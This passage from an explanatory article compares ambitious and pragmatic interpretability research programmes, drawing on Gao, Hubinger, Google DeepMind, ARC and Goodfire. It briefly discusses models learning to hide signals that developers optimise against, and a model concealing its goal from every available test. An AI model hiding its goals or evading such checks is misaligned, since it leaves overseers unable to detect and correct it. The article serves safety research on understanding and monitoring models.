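Gao would start with small models, because a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, might teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. This suggests that researchers could climb several levels on a small model before moving to a larger one, an order that Hubinger's tree leaves out. A commenter on the tree had noted that researchers might reach level 6 quickly for simple classifiers of handwritten digits, but asked whether that would help with language models. That depends on whether large models reuse the patterns found in small ones.

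### What divides the two programmes

Both sides want measurable progress, and Google DeepMind describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several that might still succeed with more time. They disagree mainly about how likely that is. One reader of Gao's essay thought full understanding was unattainable, because answering even one question about a model would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere invalidates the answer. The reader had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but found them difficult to make in practice, for instance because networks compensate when a researcher switches off a component. The reader added that if ambitious researchers settle for approximations, it is unclear what still separates them from pragmatic ones.

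Another reader defended the ambitious programme with an argument close to Hubinger's. On this view, pragmatic methods are of limited use because they find a signal and then optimise against it, which encourages models to hide it. A deeper understanding might let developers correct the cause of a problem, and might be harder to evade. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a different criticism, that comparing every method with easy-to-run behavioural tests favours work that does well in those comparisons, whether or not it produces understanding.

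The pragmatic programme has the better record for a developer who has to release a model within months, since its methods have already changed what auditors found in a commercial model. The case for the ambitious programme is stronger for problems that proxy tasks can't represent, such as a model that hides its goal from every available test. Neither programme makes monitoring training its main aim, although Hubinger and ARC both expect it to provide an answer to such a model. Goodfire comes closer with its plan to guide what a model learns at every step, but calls this a long-term goal that it has only begun to work towards.
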